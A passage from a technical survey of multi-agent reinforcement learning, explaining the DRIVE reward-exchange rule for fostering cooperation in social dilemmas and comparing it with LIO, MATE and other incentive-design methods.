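| Who sends a request | Agent's reward for learning |
|---|---|
| Neither agent | Its own latest reward |
| Only this agent | The other's average reward |
| Only the other agent | Both latest rewards, minus its own average |
| Both agents | The other's latest and average rewards, minus its own average |

When an agent sends a request, its own latest reward is left out of the sum, so it can't profit directly from exploiting the other agent. Altmann and colleagues prove that swapping the payoffs of a lone defector and a lone cooperator makes cooperation the dominant strategy in any two-player prisoner's dilemma.

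The swap is exact if the cooperator's average has fallen to the payoff of being exploited, which requires repeated defection. If both players instead cooperate for 49 rounds and one defects in the 50th, the defector receives the other's average, which is -1.04, while cooperating would have given it -1. The changed averages can also lower its reward slightly in later rounds. Altmann and colleagues chose the average so that the rule responds to systematic exploitation rather than single noisy outcomes.

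They also prove that rescaling all rewards, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change what DRIVE agents learn, provided the agents normalize their returns and the change is the same for every agent. The theorem doesn't cover a sensor that fails in only one agent, which would distort the comparison between agents. They don't prove that learning converges.

### What DRIVE needs from its agents

DRIVE can be used without knowing the other agents' learning rules, but it depends on their honesty. A defector that sends no request keeps its 0, instead of getting -3, in any round when the exploited neighbor also sends none. Altmann and colleagues argue that the defector gains no stable advantage, because it also gives up the benefits of the exchange. They consider false replies more serious, since a neighbor that exaggerates its loss can impose an unjustified penalty. If no agent follows DRIVE's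 exchange rule, they are all ordinary learners again. Defectors face a penalty as long as each agent that ignores the rule has at least one neighbor that follows it.

The exchanged rewards also affect only learning, so each agent has to reduce its own reward when the rule requires it. An owner could skip this step and train its agent on the game's rewards alone. In LIO, a recipient's owner has less reason to ignore the incentives because they are never negative. They can still lead the recipient to give up rewards from the game, though.

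The experimental evidence is stronger for DRIVE than for the other methods in this section. In the tests that also included LIO, with up to twelve agents, DRIVE cooperated about as much as MATE when the rewards stayed the same, slightly more in the four-agent Coin Game and slightly less in Harvest. When the rewards changed during training, MATE's cooperation mostly collapsed, while DRIVE's dipped only when the rewards came close to zero and recovered afterwards.

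### Comparison with the gradient method

| Method | What it needs to know | Experience needed | Largest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIO | Recipients' policies and learning rule, or fitted policies | Two episodes per update | Five-player Escape Room, two-player Cleanup; weaker results with twelve agents |
| Two-timescale giver | Nothing about the update, but needs repeated learning runs | One result per learning run | Two-player Escape Room with fixed roles |
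| Huang and colleagues | The game and a list containing the true rule | One run, after training in simulators | Ten players with two actions; two players on a grid |
| Widmer and colleagues | Population's behavior; agents with no adaptive regret | Many rounds, by the bound | None |
| Dogan and colleagues | Recipient's choices and a limit on its mistakes | Many rounds, by the bound | One recipient |
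| Vasileiou and colleagues | Form of the recipients' costs; immediate best responses | Random rates in roughly $t^{2/3}$ of $t$ rounds | Three independent recipients |
| DRIVE | Honest reports of rewards | Ordinary training | Twelve agents |

The table doesn't show how the methods rank by the amount of experience they need, because only LIO and DRIVE come from the same test, in which Altmann and colleagues trained both for 40,000 episodes. Simulated experience also requires a good simulator, but is easy to generate with one. LIO has the advantage of getting information from every update, even while its payments are still too small to persuade A2 to pull the lever. A giver that waits for the outcome of a learning run sees little difference between two such payments.

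The guarantees for unknown recipients also come from easier games than those LIO targets. The agents in Huang and colleagues' main tests either had a good equilibrium to reach or had no rewards of their own. Dogan and colleagues study a single recipient and Vasileiou and colleagues study independent ones, so neither setting includes a dilemma among learners. Widmer and colleagues allow a conflict between individual and group interests, but only in very large populations, and the incentives may cost far more than necessary.

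Of these methods, only DRIVE has been tested in social dilemmas with more than two learners, but its rule doesn't suit every dilemma. In the one-step Escape Room, suppose A2 always pulls the lever for a reward of -1 and A1 leaves through the door for a reward of 10. A1 sends a request and A2 doesn't, so A1 learns from A2's average reward of -1, while A2 learns from a reward of 10. This reverses the roles, so neither agent has an incentive to be the one at the door. Altmann and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover this game, and their tests don't include it. With LIO, A1 can learn to give A2 just enough reward to make pulling the lever worthwhile and keep most of the 10.
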